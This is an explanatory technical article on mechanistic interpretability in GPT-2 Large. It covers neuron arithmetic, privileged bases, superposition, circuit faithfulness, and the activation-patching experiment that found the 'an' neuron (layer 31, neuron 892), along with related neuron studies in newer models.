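# Finding individual neurons in the circuits of GPT-2 Large, and how this differs from finding directions

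## GPT-2 Large, its neurons, and what counts as part of a circuit

GPT-2 Large is a language model with 774 million parameters. OpenAI released it in August 2019, six months after the smallest GPT-2 model (*GPT-2 6-month follow-up*). Given a piece of text, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. It is tiny by current standards and its weights are public, so it remains convenient to study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, what a trained network computes.

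That work needs a unit small enough to examine. The unit could be a neuron, which is a single hidden unit of the network. Researchers have found neurons in GPT-2 Large whose roles are fairly easy to state. The best known makes the model more likely to predict the word "an". The unit could also be a direction, which is a vector that researchers fit to recordings of the network's activity and that need not align with any one neuron. Researchers find such vectors by training auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They still disagree about which unit is better, and much of the dispute depends on what a neuron in this model computes.

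### The model

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four models of one design. The one now known as GPT-2 Large has 36 layers. It processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, each a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of 50,257. The paper lists the model as having 762 million parameters, but OpenAI later noted in its code repository that the original counts were wrong, and the corrected figure is 774 million.

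At every token position, the model keeps a vector of 1,280 numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token (its embedding) and one for its position in the text. Each layer then adds to it twice. First, 20 attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Then an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each position separately. No layer overwrites the stream, so its final value is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers interact through it.

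Each MLP has 5,120 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*). The model has 36 layers, and so 184,320 neurons. Each neuron has 1,280 input weights, one bias and 1,280 output weights, so together the neurons have about 472 million parameters, roughly three fifths of the model's total.

OpenAI's code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, is short enough that one can follow a neuron through it. Write x for the residual stream just before the MLP. The model first applies LayerNorm, an operation that shifts and rescales the 1,280 numbers so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Call the result x̂. Neuron i, with input weights uᵢ and bias bᵢ, computes its activation aᵢ:

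aᵢ = GELU(uᵢ · x̂ + bᵢ)

The dot product uᵢ · x̂ is large when the normalised stream points the same way as the input weights. GELU is a smooth nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost alone and squashes large negative ones almost to zero: 2 becomes about 1.95 and −2 becomes about −0.05. The neuron's activation then multiplies its output weights wᵢ, a second vector of 1,280 numbers, and the MLP adds up the results:

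MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₅₁₂₀w₅₁₂₀ + c

where c is a constant bias vector. This is an exact rewriting of the layer. The only things in it that change from one text to another are the activations.

Each neuron in GPT-2 Large has one input vector and one output vector because the model's MLPs are not gated. In the gated MLPs of many newer models, a neuron's activation is the product of two values, each computed from the residual stream with a separate input vector.

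### From a neuron to a token's score

After the last layer the model applies one more LayerNorm and takes the dot product of the result with the embedding eₜ of each token t, using the same embeddings as at the input. The result is the token's logit, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum that contains aᵢwᵢ for every neuron, one can substitute the sum into the formula for the logit and pick out the term that belongs to neuron i:

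direct contribution of neuron i to token t = aᵢ × (e′ₜ · w′ᵢ) / σ

Here e′ₜ is the token's embedding with each coordinate multiplied by the final LayerNorm's learned scale, w′ᵢ is the neuron's output weights with their mean subtracted, and σ is the standard deviation of the 1,280 numbers in the final stream (up to a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. A neuron contributes a lot to a token's logit when it is strongly active and its output weights point along that token's embedding.

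But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a neuron can add a lot to one token's logit without changing its probability much. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits raises this probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 also raises it to 0.20, even though it adds twice as much to the first token's logit. Many experiments therefore measure a logit difference, which is one token's logit minus a rival token's, so that anything a neuron adds equally to both cancels out.

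The formula also only approximates the effect of silencing the neuron. The numerator splits into one term per component, but the divisor, σ, depends on the whole stream, including the neuron in question. If silencing a neuron lowered σ by 10%, every other component's contribution would grow by about 11%, and the neuron's own term would include none of that change.

This correction is small for most neurons, but not for those that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls entropy neurons. These are in the final layer, and their output weights are very large but nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings, so their direct contribution is close to zero. When the paper artificially raises such a neuron's activation, σ rises sharply, all the logits shrink together, and the model becomes less certain while ranking the tokens almost as before. In GPT-2 Small, *Confidence Regulation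 Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compares the total effect of these neurons with the effect that bypasses LayerNorm, and finds that a significant part of it runs through LayerNorm. A survey of GPT-2 neurons that relied on direct contributions alone would miss them.

Removing LayerNorm eliminates the approximation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and Schaeffer (2025) removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model, which made predictions slightly worse (cross-entropy loss rose by 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest). In the altered models, direct logit attribution is exact and the neurons that regulate confidence are inactive. These models differ slightly from the ones OpenAI released, so exact results for the altered GPT-2 Large are still only approximate for the original.

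A larger omission is that the formula counts only a neuron's direct effect, not its effects through later layers. A neuron in layer 5 adds its output to a stream that 30 later layers take as input, and any of them may respond to it. Only neurons in the last layer have no such indirect effects, because only the final LayerNorm comes after them.

### Neurons already are directions

Both uᵢ and wᵢ are vectors in the 1,280-dimensional space of the residual stream, so each neuron has two directions. Researchers say that a neuron "reads" along its input weights, meaning that its activation depends on how far the normalised stream extends in that direction, and "writes" along its output weights. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) say that a neuron acts as a linear probe on the stream when it reads. A linear probe is one of the standard direction-based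 tools, a vector that a researcher trains to detect some property from a model's activations. A neuron's input weights, however, come from the training of GPT-2 itself.

Everyone in the "neurons or directions" dispute works with directions, so the name is slightly misleading. They disagree about whether to use the 184,320 pairs that the model came with or to fit a new set to its activations.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue for using the model's own neurons rather than a fitted set of directions. A fitted set reproduces the network's activations only imperfectly, which leaves an error term that nobody can interpret, and training it takes extra computation. Neurons need no extra training, and their contributions add up exactly to the layer's output. The argument for fitting new directions is that neurons may be the wrong units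 to interpret. Whether that worry is reasonable depends on why anyone would expect a neuron to mean something.

### Privileged bases

Any vector space has infinitely many sets of axes. The 1,280 coordinates of the residual stream are one set for that space, and the 5,120 neurons of an MLP are one set for another, but it isn't obvious that either set deserves special attention. The concept of a privileged basis is meant to identify the axes that do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special, and generally reserves the word "neuron" for those directions.

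The residual stream fails this test. Suppose we apply a rotation R of 1,280-dimensional space to every vector that the model adds to the stream, and to every vector of input weights that it uses to read from the stream. Rotation preserves dot products, (Ru) · (Rx) = u · x, so each neuron receives the same number as before. The model computes the same function even though all 1,280 coordinates are different, so the architecture gives no reason to choose the old coordinates over the new ones.

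(LayerNorm looks like an objection, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and scales each one separately. But those steps are linear, and one can merge them into the neighbouring weights before rotating. What is left is division by the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change.)

The same trick fails inside the MLP because GELU acts separately on each of the 5,120 neurons' inputs. Suppose two neurons have inputs (2, −2). GELU turns these into roughly (1.95, −0.05), so one neuron is active and the other is not. Now rotate the inputs clockwise by 45 degrees before applying GELU. They become (0, −2.83), which GELU turns into about (0, −0.01). Rotating back gives practically (0, 0), so the active neuron's signal is lost. A general rotation of the hidden layer changes the function the MLP computes, and no adjustment of the surrounding weights can compensate.

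An MLP's activations, the 5,120 numbers just after GELU, have a privileged basis, but its output, the 1,280 numbers it adds to the residual stream, does not, even though only a matrix multiplication separates the two. A researcher who treats each coordinate of the output as a "neuron" is therefore studying arbitrary axes.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation argument on an Anthropic model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, the same width as GPT-2 Large's. They simplified its LayerNorm so that rotation should make no difference, multiplied a random rotation into the weights, and found only a minuscule change in the loss. But they also found that a trained model can depart from the symmetry of its architecture. In a typical layer of the unsimplified model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates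 took on extreme values, which should hardly ever happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

Neurons form a privileged basis, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

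### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects some of the evidence, including 2020 work by Mor Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. Later work on Pythia, a family of open language models, also found many polysemantic neurons, along with sparse combinations of neurons that picked out a concept more cleanly. None of this evidence is about GPT-2 Large, but there is no obvious reason to expect GPT-2 Large to be different.

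The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, some property of the input that the network represents, though Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in their toy-model paper and don't commit to any. At most 5,120 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of 5,120 dimensions, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically only about 0.014. The drawback is interference: when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly present too. If most features are absent most of the time, such interference is rare and a nonlinearity can filter out much of it, so the extra features can be worth the interference they cause.

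Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, for example five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were usually absent, it packed in extra ones along overlapping directions. A version without the nonlinearity never packed in extra features. This shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but the researchers write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

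Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. If a layer has three neurons and three features, and the features lie along perpendicular directions tilted relative to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to all three features. The neurons are then polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because three perpendicular features fit in three dimensions. A rotation would align each feature with its own axis. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, in a space with no privileged basis such as the residual stream, which has no neurons. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore shows that the neuron's axis is not a clean unit for what the layer represents, but not how many features there are or what method would recover them.

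Halfway through GPT-2 Large, 18 layers have added the output of 92,160 neurons to a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. That is 72 neurons for each dimension, so their output vectors have to overlap. A direction in the stream therefore cannot identify the neuron that produced it, and finding which neurons contributed requires looking at their activations.

### Circuits

Researchers want to explain a model's behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject, and they usually call the explanation a circuit. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computational graph, the network of steps that turns input into output on some task. The nodes are individual units, such as neurons or fitted directions, and the edges show which nodes causally influence which. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. GPT-2 Large therefore has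 about 1.8 million neuron nodes on a ten-token prompt, and a circuit that used more than a small fraction of them wouldn't explain much.

To test a proposed circuit, one replaces activations with their averages over some set of texts, a procedure called mean ablation, and watches a measure such as the logit difference. Two quantities matter:

- Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The ideal is 1.
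- Completeness is the share that survives when the circuit itself is ablated. The ideal, confusingly, is 0.

Faithfulness and completeness are both measured against a baseline in which every node is ablated. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the fully ablated one has 0. If the circuit alone gives 3, its faithfulness is 0.75. If the model without the circuit still gives 2, completeness is 0.5, which means the nodes outside the circuit can produce half the logit difference. A set of neurons can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness when the model has backup routes.

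### Correlation, effect and membership

These definitions let us separate three claims that discussions of neurons tend to conflate. An imaginary neuron that someone has labelled "the month neuron" can illustrate them.

The label may mean that the neuron's activation correlates with months, so that it is high when the text mentions a month or is about to mention one, and low otherwise. Researchers can establish this by running the model on a lot of text and recording activations, without changing anything in the model. The correlation doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron.

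Or it may mean that the neuron affects the output, so that changing its activation makes months more or less likely. Testing this requires an intervention. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both readings on neurons of GPT-2 XL, using descriptions written by GPT-4. They checked whether a neuron activated on all and only the texts that fitted its description, and whether it causally mediated the concept described. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal efficacy on the second. The descriptions may be partly at fault, since a neuron can have a real effect that GPT-4 failed to describe. Still, these results are a strong reason not to infer a neuron's effect from the texts that activate it. The inference is also unsafe in the other direction, since entropy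 neurons have a marked effect on the output but promote no particular word.

The strongest claim is that the neuron belongs to a circuit for predicting months. Supporting it requires knowing which earlier components raise the neuron's activation in the relevant texts, and whether its output affects the logits directly or through later layers. Ablating the neuron establishes neither. If the probability of "March" falls when the neuron is ablated, the model was relying on it somehow, but the same drop would occur whether the neuron detects dates, detects capitalised words in general, or adds a constant output that later layers depend on.

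Knittel and Pfister look for small sets of earlier components that account for a neuron's activation in models including GPT-2 Large. They point out that their tests show such a set is sufficient but not that it is necessary, so another set might also account for the activation.

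## Swapping one neuron's activation: the experiment that found the "an" neuron

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. GPT-2 predicts one token at a time, so to choose the right article it must already have some information about a word it has not yet produced. In January 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo spent a 48-hour hackathon looking for the part of GPT-2 that makes this choice. On the prompt they studied, one neuron of GPT-2 Large (layer 31, neuron 892) accounted for about half of the shift from "a" to "an". *We Discovered An Neuron* describes it as "largely responsible" for predicting "an".

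The experiment used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Unlike recording activations, patching can show that a neuron affects the output.

### The apple and the lemon

The method needs two prompts that are almost identical but lead the model to different predictions. Miller and Neo found it surprisingly hard to make " an" (the token includes the leading space) the top prediction of GPT-2 Small, so they eventually switched to GPT-2 Large. They suspect that smaller models predict "a" instead because it is the more common word. GPT-2 Large also predicted " an" too rarely, but it was good enough to work with.

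The prompt that worked stops just before the article: "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gives " an" a 64% probability as the next token. The pear sentence sets up the pattern, and without it the model tended to predict other continuations, such as "picked up".

For the second prompt, they changed only "apple" to "lemon", and the model predicted " a" instead. Researchers call the apple prompt "clean" and the lemon prompt "corrupted", although nothing is wrong with the lemon sentence.

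Both prompts call for an article, so a component that only detects that an article is due should have about the same activation in both runs, and copying that activation from one run to the other will change almost nothing. The experiment can therefore find components that help choose between "a" and "an", but not those that only help decide whether to use an article.

### From 36 layers to one

Before patching anything, Miller and Neo used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if that layer were the last. They plotted the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" after each layer. On the apple prompt, the stream moved towards " a" over the earlier layers, then the difference jumped in favour of " an" after the MLP of layer 31. They guessed that the earlier layers mostly determine that an article is needed, which favours " a" because it is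 more common, and that " an" only overtakes it at layer 31.

The jump doesn't show that layer 31 distinguishes apples from lemons, because the logit lens follows a single run. If the layer raised " an" just as much on the lemon prompt, the plot for the apple prompt would look the same. Testing this requires both prompts:

1. Run the model on the apple prompt and save the output of every layer.
2. Run it on the lemon prompt and record the logit difference.
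3. Run it on the lemon prompt again, replacing one layer's output with the saved output from the apple run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat for the other layers.

Miller and Neo scored each patch by the share of the original logit difference that it restored:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose it is 2 on the apple prompt, −1 on the lemon prompt and 0.5 on the lemon prompt after a patch. The patch moved it by 1.5, which is half of the 3-point gap between the two prompts, so recovery is 50%. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, 1 means it fully restored the apple result, and a negative value means it pushed the model further towards " a".

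In this invented example, the patch also makes the model favour " an", since 0.5 is positive. A 50% recovery doesn't always do this. If the clean difference were 1 and the corrupted difference −2, the same recovery would give −0.5, and the model would still favour " a".

The MLPs of layers 0 and 31 stood out. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the hackathon, suspects that the layer 0 MLP, GPT-2's first, acts as an extension of the token embedding and that later layers get most of their information about a word's identity from its output. If so, replacing that output at the position of "lemon" is almost like changing the word back to "apple", which would restore the prediction without revealing anything about how the model chooses articles. The attention results suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" at around layer 26, so layer 31 was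 the natural place to look for the choice of article.

Patching the MLP of layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. The logit lens had made this layer look responsible for nearly everything, and Miller and Neo wrote in a reply to a reader that they weren't sure why the patching figure was so low. They suggested that a later MLP, perhaps that of layer 33, adds to the " a" logit in the lemon run and that patching layer 31 barely affects this. Part of the gap could also arise because the logit lens includes everything the layer adds on the apple prompt, while patching includes only what it adds beyond its contribution on the lemon prompt. If the layer added 2 to the difference on the apple prompt and 0.5 on the lemon prompt, patching would directly restore only 1.5.

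### Patching 5,120 neurons one at a time

Miller and Neo then repeated the procedure for each neuron in layer 31. This works because an MLP has only one hidden layer. Every neuron in it computes its activation from the same normalised stream, and none takes another's activation as input. Changing one therefore leaves the other 5,119 as they were, and the layer's output changes by exactly

(aᵢ on the apple prompt − aᵢ on the lemon prompt) × wᵢ

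where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and wᵢ its output weights. Neurons in different layers don't have this independence. Patching a neuron in layer 20 changes the input to layer 31, so the neurons there may change too. Even for a neuron in layer 31, the measured effect includes whatever layers 32 to 35 do in response.

Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, slightly more than the 49% recovered by patching the whole layer, which includes neuron 892. This can happen when patching the layer's other neurons lowers the logit difference. With the invented numbers from above, patching neuron 892 would raise the logit difference by 1.50 and patching the whole layer would raise it by 1.47, so the other neurons would together lower it by 0.03.

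Miller and Neo's conclusion that the rest of the layer doesn't help is right about its net effect, but some of the other neurons could still be helping. In the example, a few dozen might add 0.40 in total while others subtract 0.43. The neurons' separate effects also may not add up exactly to their combined effect, because the final LayerNorm and the later layers are nonlinear. Patching the other 5,119 neurons together, while leaving neuron 892 at its lemon value, would test their combined effect.

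The patching result also doesn't show how the neuron raises the difference. It could increase the logit of " an", decrease the logit of " a", or write something to the residual stream that causes a later layer to do either. The neuron's output weights line up unusually well with the embedding of " an", which suggests the first option.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

Copying neuron 892's activation from the apple run was enough to restore half of the difference while the other neurons in the layer kept their lemon values. This doesn't show that the model needs the neuron to predict " an".

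To see why, suppose a later layer boosts " an" whenever either of two neurons is active. Copying one of them into the lemon run restores the whole boost, but silencing one in the apple run has no effect, because the other is still active. If the later layer instead boosts " an" only when both neurons are active, copying one into the lemon run does nothing, even though silencing either one in the apple run would remove the boost. Patching into the lemon run can therefore attribute the whole boost to a neuron that has a backup, and none of it to a neuron that works only together with another.

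To test whether neuron 892 is necessary, one can patch in the opposite direction, copying its lemon activation into the apple run, or ablate it. In their hackathon paper, *We Discovered An Neuron*, Miller and Neo included a test they called ablation, but Nanda pointed out in his feedback that they had reversed the sign of the activation instead of setting it to zero. If the activation were 5, zeroing it would remove 5w from the layer's output, whereas reversing it would remove 10w. GELU also never goes below about −0.17, so the neuron could never produce an activation of −5, and later layers may handle the resulting input in strange ways. A drop in " an" after such a change is therefore weak evidence of how much the model would lose without the neuron. Nanda suggested replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on some other text, and considered the patching results the only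 really convincing part of the notebook.

His advice also holds for newer models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, for their effect on multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions hardly changed the logit difference. They were supplying a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, whichever city the question was about. The swap between apple and lemon avoids mistaking such a signal for information specific to one prompt, because copying a neuron's activation across has no effect if it is the same on both prompts.

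Yavuz also tested necessity directly, using two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations on a question whose answer is Simba, then measured whether "Simba" overtook "Scar". In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, such patches flipped the answer on 28 of 32 questions. Random sets of 12 neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12. The smallest subset that could flip an answer had one to eight neurons, depending on the question and model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone.

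These are the backups described above, but in real models. Such alternatives were much more common when the original logit difference was below 4 (13 of 15 questions) than when it was higher (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. The pattern makes sense, since a small change can switch the answer when a model barely prefers one over the other. It is also a reason to look at the recovery score as well as which token the model predicts.

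Much of the effect came from disrupting the neurons rather than from information about Simba. When Yavuz copied activations from an unrelated two-step question, the logit difference also fell by a typical 85% to 92%. Disruption is less likely to explain the result for neuron 892, because random damage can easily make a model lose its answer but is much less likely to move it towards the correct article, as that patch did.

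### One pair of prompts

All the patching evidence for neuron 892 comes from one pair of prompts. A reader also worried that the choice between "a" and "an" seemed suspiciously convenient, and that the result might come from trying many simple tasks and reporting the one that worked.

Miller and Neo replied that it was the first task they had investigated. They had no particular reason to choose it over, say, "this" versus "that", but they kept going once they saw how large an effect a single neuron had. They had modelled the prompts on an earlier study of GPT-2 Small, in which the clean and corrupted prompts also led to two known answers, which made each component's effect easy to measure. They agreed that patching could establish the neuron's importance only for this prompt, and said this was why they also examined its weights and its behaviour on other text.

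I see no reason to doubt this, and a 48-hour hackathon doesn't leave much time for trying dozens of tasks. 

Miller and Neo searched for a prompt on which the model strongly favoured " an", then picked the best of 5,120 neurons on that prompt. Both steps made a striking result more likely, and the neuron's share could well be smaller on other prompts. A recovery of 50% is too large to be luck, so it is evidence that such neurons exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. The hackathon's judges seem to have thought similarly, since they ranked clementneo's entry first for reproducibility and eleventh for generality.

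The way a researcher corrupts the prompt also affects the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, three or five adjacent layers at a time, on prompts that test factual knowledge. They corrupted the prompts either by adding random noise to the subject's embedding or by substituting a different subject. The effect appeared more concentrated in the early-middle layers with noise than with substitution. Miller and Neo substituted a word, which keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence, but a different substitution might have highlighted different components.

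### Earlier swaps in GPT-2

Nanda wrote in his feedback that he hadn't seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before. Researchers had been swapping the activations of what they called neurons in GPT-2 since 2020, but they used the word differently.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which was about 0.14 for this prompt in their worked example. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave one neuron the value it would have had with "man". The change in the ratio, divided by the original ratio, is the neuron's indirect effect. This method is activation patching. The name "causal mediation analysis" comes from medical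 statistics, where researchers separate a drug's direct effect from its effect through some intermediate cause.

They reported neuron results for five sizes of GPT-2, including Large, using 2,873 prompts:

| GPT-2 model | Distil | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of single neurons, added up | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Effect of swapping all neurons together | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

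Vig and colleagues conclude from the gap between the rows that neurons amplify one another's effects, but some of the gap must come from measuring a ratio of probabilities. Suppose swapping any one of ten neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.5, whether or not the others are swapped. Each neuron has an effect of 0.5, so the effects add up to 5, but swapping all ten multiplies the ratio by about 58, an effect of about 57. The same ten effects would add up if measured as logit differences, which is why Miller and Neo's score, based on logit differences, doesn't have this problem.

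A more important difference is that these neurons are the 1,280 coordinates of each layer's output in GPT-2 Large, not the 5,120 hidden units of each layer's MLP. They are axes of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The paper reports that in the smallest model, a coordinate with a large effect in one layer often had a similar effect in the next. This is what one would expect if both layers were passing along the same stream.

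Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to verb agreement in the same five sizes of GPT-2. They changed a subject from singular to plural or the reverse, copied single neurons' activations from one version of the sentence to the other, and measured the change in the model's preference between verb forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". When the verb came straight after the subject, the effects of the top neurons grew towards the later layers. When other words came in between, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the final layer. They take this as a sign of two separate mechanisms.

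They also found that the strongest effects per layer were always weaker in larger models, and more spread out across layers. If that carried over to MLP neurons, one with as large a share as neuron 892 would be harder to find in a bigger model. But their neurons are also coordinates of the residual stream, so this is only a hint. Miller and Neo extended the swap to the hidden units of an MLP, where there is at least some reason to expect a single unit to mean something.

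### Single neurons in newer models

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of how far a single-neuron result generalizes. It studies Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, for example, E2B, the smallest of the four models tested, got most of the first 47 entries right and then filled the rest of the list with "Volans".

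They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of how much each contributed to a loop, then edited the output weights of the best candidates and let the models generate full answers. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output weights (layer 10, neuron 3513) eliminated all 13 loops in 128 generations, but this was on the same prompts and random seeds used to choose the edit. On new seeds and mostly reworded prompts, the edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 generations. It fixed five loops and caused three new ones, a difference well within chance. The model also finished its answers naturally less often, 81 times instead of 90.

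Nanda had criticised the same sign reversal in the hackathon paper, and here too it does more than remove a neuron. Zeroing the three strongest candidates in layer 10 had left four loops, which Lazaridis and colleagues interpret as other neurons in the layer sustaining the failure. Reversing the neuron's sign may have worked by pushing against the loop, so its success is weak evidence that the neuron had been causing the loops.

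Other edits worked better on new prompts. In the larger E4B model, zeroing three of 430,080 neurons reduced loops on these prompts from 18 to 2 out of 96, and did better than all five random edits of the same size. But the 31B model needed an edit of 1,062 neurons. The rankings were also unstable, and a neuron near the top for one loop often ranked far lower for another. When the researchers repeated the ranking on different loops from the same prompt, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in the 31B model.

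A loop develops over hundreds of tokens and can arise in many more ways than a choice between two articles, so one would expect a single neuron to be less reliable there. Yavuz's patches are closer to Miller and Neo's experiment because they also target the next token. The patches worked about equally well on rewordings of the same question, and the ranking of subsets by effect stayed nearly the same. On different two-step questions, the same neurons typically shifted the logit difference by only 9% to 18% of its original size, compared with more than 150% on the question Yavuz had selected them for.

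The equivalent test for neuron 892 would be to repeat the patch on many other pairs of prompts, with different nouns and sentence structures. Miller and Neo did check the neuron on about ten million tokens of other text, but they only recorded its activation and did not patch it.

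## Reading a neuron's role from its weights and checking it against text

Patching on a single pair of prompts showed that neuron 892 accounted for half of the shift from "a" to "an". The neuron's output weights are the same on every prompt, so they are a clue to what it does on other prompts. Miller and Neo compared those weights with the embeddings of GPT-2's tokens, then recorded the neuron's activation on a large sample of ordinary text.

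### Congruence

In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), the forum post that extended their hackathon project, Miller and Neo define a neuron's congruence with a token as the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the token's embedding:

congruence of neuron i with token t = wᵢ · eₜ

A neuron's congruence with a token is its direct contribution to that token's logit per unit of activation, before the final LayerNorm rescales it. If a neuron's congruence is 3 with " an" and 1 with " a", each unit of activation adds 2 to the difference between the two logits, before that rescaling.

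Neuron 892's congruence with " an" was far higher than with ordinary tokens such as " any" and " had". Only a few tokens stood out, including the variants " An", "An" and "an". Some other neurons also had fairly high congruence with " an", but neuron 892's was much higher. This fits the simplest explanation of the patching result, that the neuron adds something close to the embedding of " an" to the residual stream and so raises that token's logit directly.

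### Ten million tokens of text

Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large on about ten million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, in chunks of 1,024 tokens. At each position they recorded neuron 892's activation and whether " an" was the model's top prediction. They grouped the activations into buckets 0.2 wide and calculated how often " an" was the top prediction in each bucket.

" an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and almost always when the activation was above 10. The model predicted " an" only about 1,500 times in total, or at 0.015% of positions, so the prediction was thousands of times more common than usual when the neuron activated strongly.

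Activations above 10 must also be rare. If " an" is the top prediction at almost every such position, the sample can't contain many more than 1,500 of them. Each of the upper buckets therefore contains few examples, which could explain some of the noise in the trend. Miller and Neo suggest that other parts of the model may also contribute to " an", or that other tokens' logits sometimes rise along with it.

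In the text itself, " an" came next about 12,000 times, eight times as often as it was the model's top prediction. The model therefore ranked another token first in at least 10,500 of those cases. This doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at choosing articles, since a position where " an" has a 40% probability and " a" has 45% counts as a miss. The check doesn't show whether neuron 892 helped at those positions.

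The graph also shows only the chance that the model predicts " an" when the neuron is active, not the chance that the neuron is active when the model predicts " an". The upper end of the graph could look the same even if neuron 892 had been inactive for half of the 1,500 predictions and the other congruent neurons had been responsible for that half. Listing the neuron's activation at those 1,500 positions would show how often it was active.

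Part of the correlation may come from earlier layers. In a reply to a reader, Miller and Neo noted that neuron 892's input weights also align with the embedding of " an", though less than its output weights do. They think the neuron is at least partly boosting a signal already present. If so, " an" would sometimes have been the model's top prediction without the neuron.

### Searching for neurons without a prompt

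GPT-2 Large has about 9.3 billion neuron-token pairs. Researchers can calculate the congruence of every pair by multiplying two weight matrices, without choosing a prompt or running the model. This lets them search the whole model for neurons like 892.

Miller and Neo's first search measured how far each token's most congruent neuron was ahead of the runner-up. They hoped that a token with one outstanding neuron would depend on that neuron. The search found layer 28, neuron 1921, which stood out for " though". But on the Pile sample, the link between its activation and predictions of " though" was much messier than the one for neuron 892.

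This was because neuron 1921 also promotes " however". Whenever it was active and the model predicted " however", that counted in the graph as a failure to predict " though". The search had checked that no other neuron strongly promotes " though", but hadn't checked whether neuron 1921 strongly promotes other tokens.

A cleanly associated pair, in Miller and Neo's sense, has to meet both conditions:

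- The neuron is much more congruent with the token than any other neuron is.
- The neuron is much more congruent with the token than with any other token.

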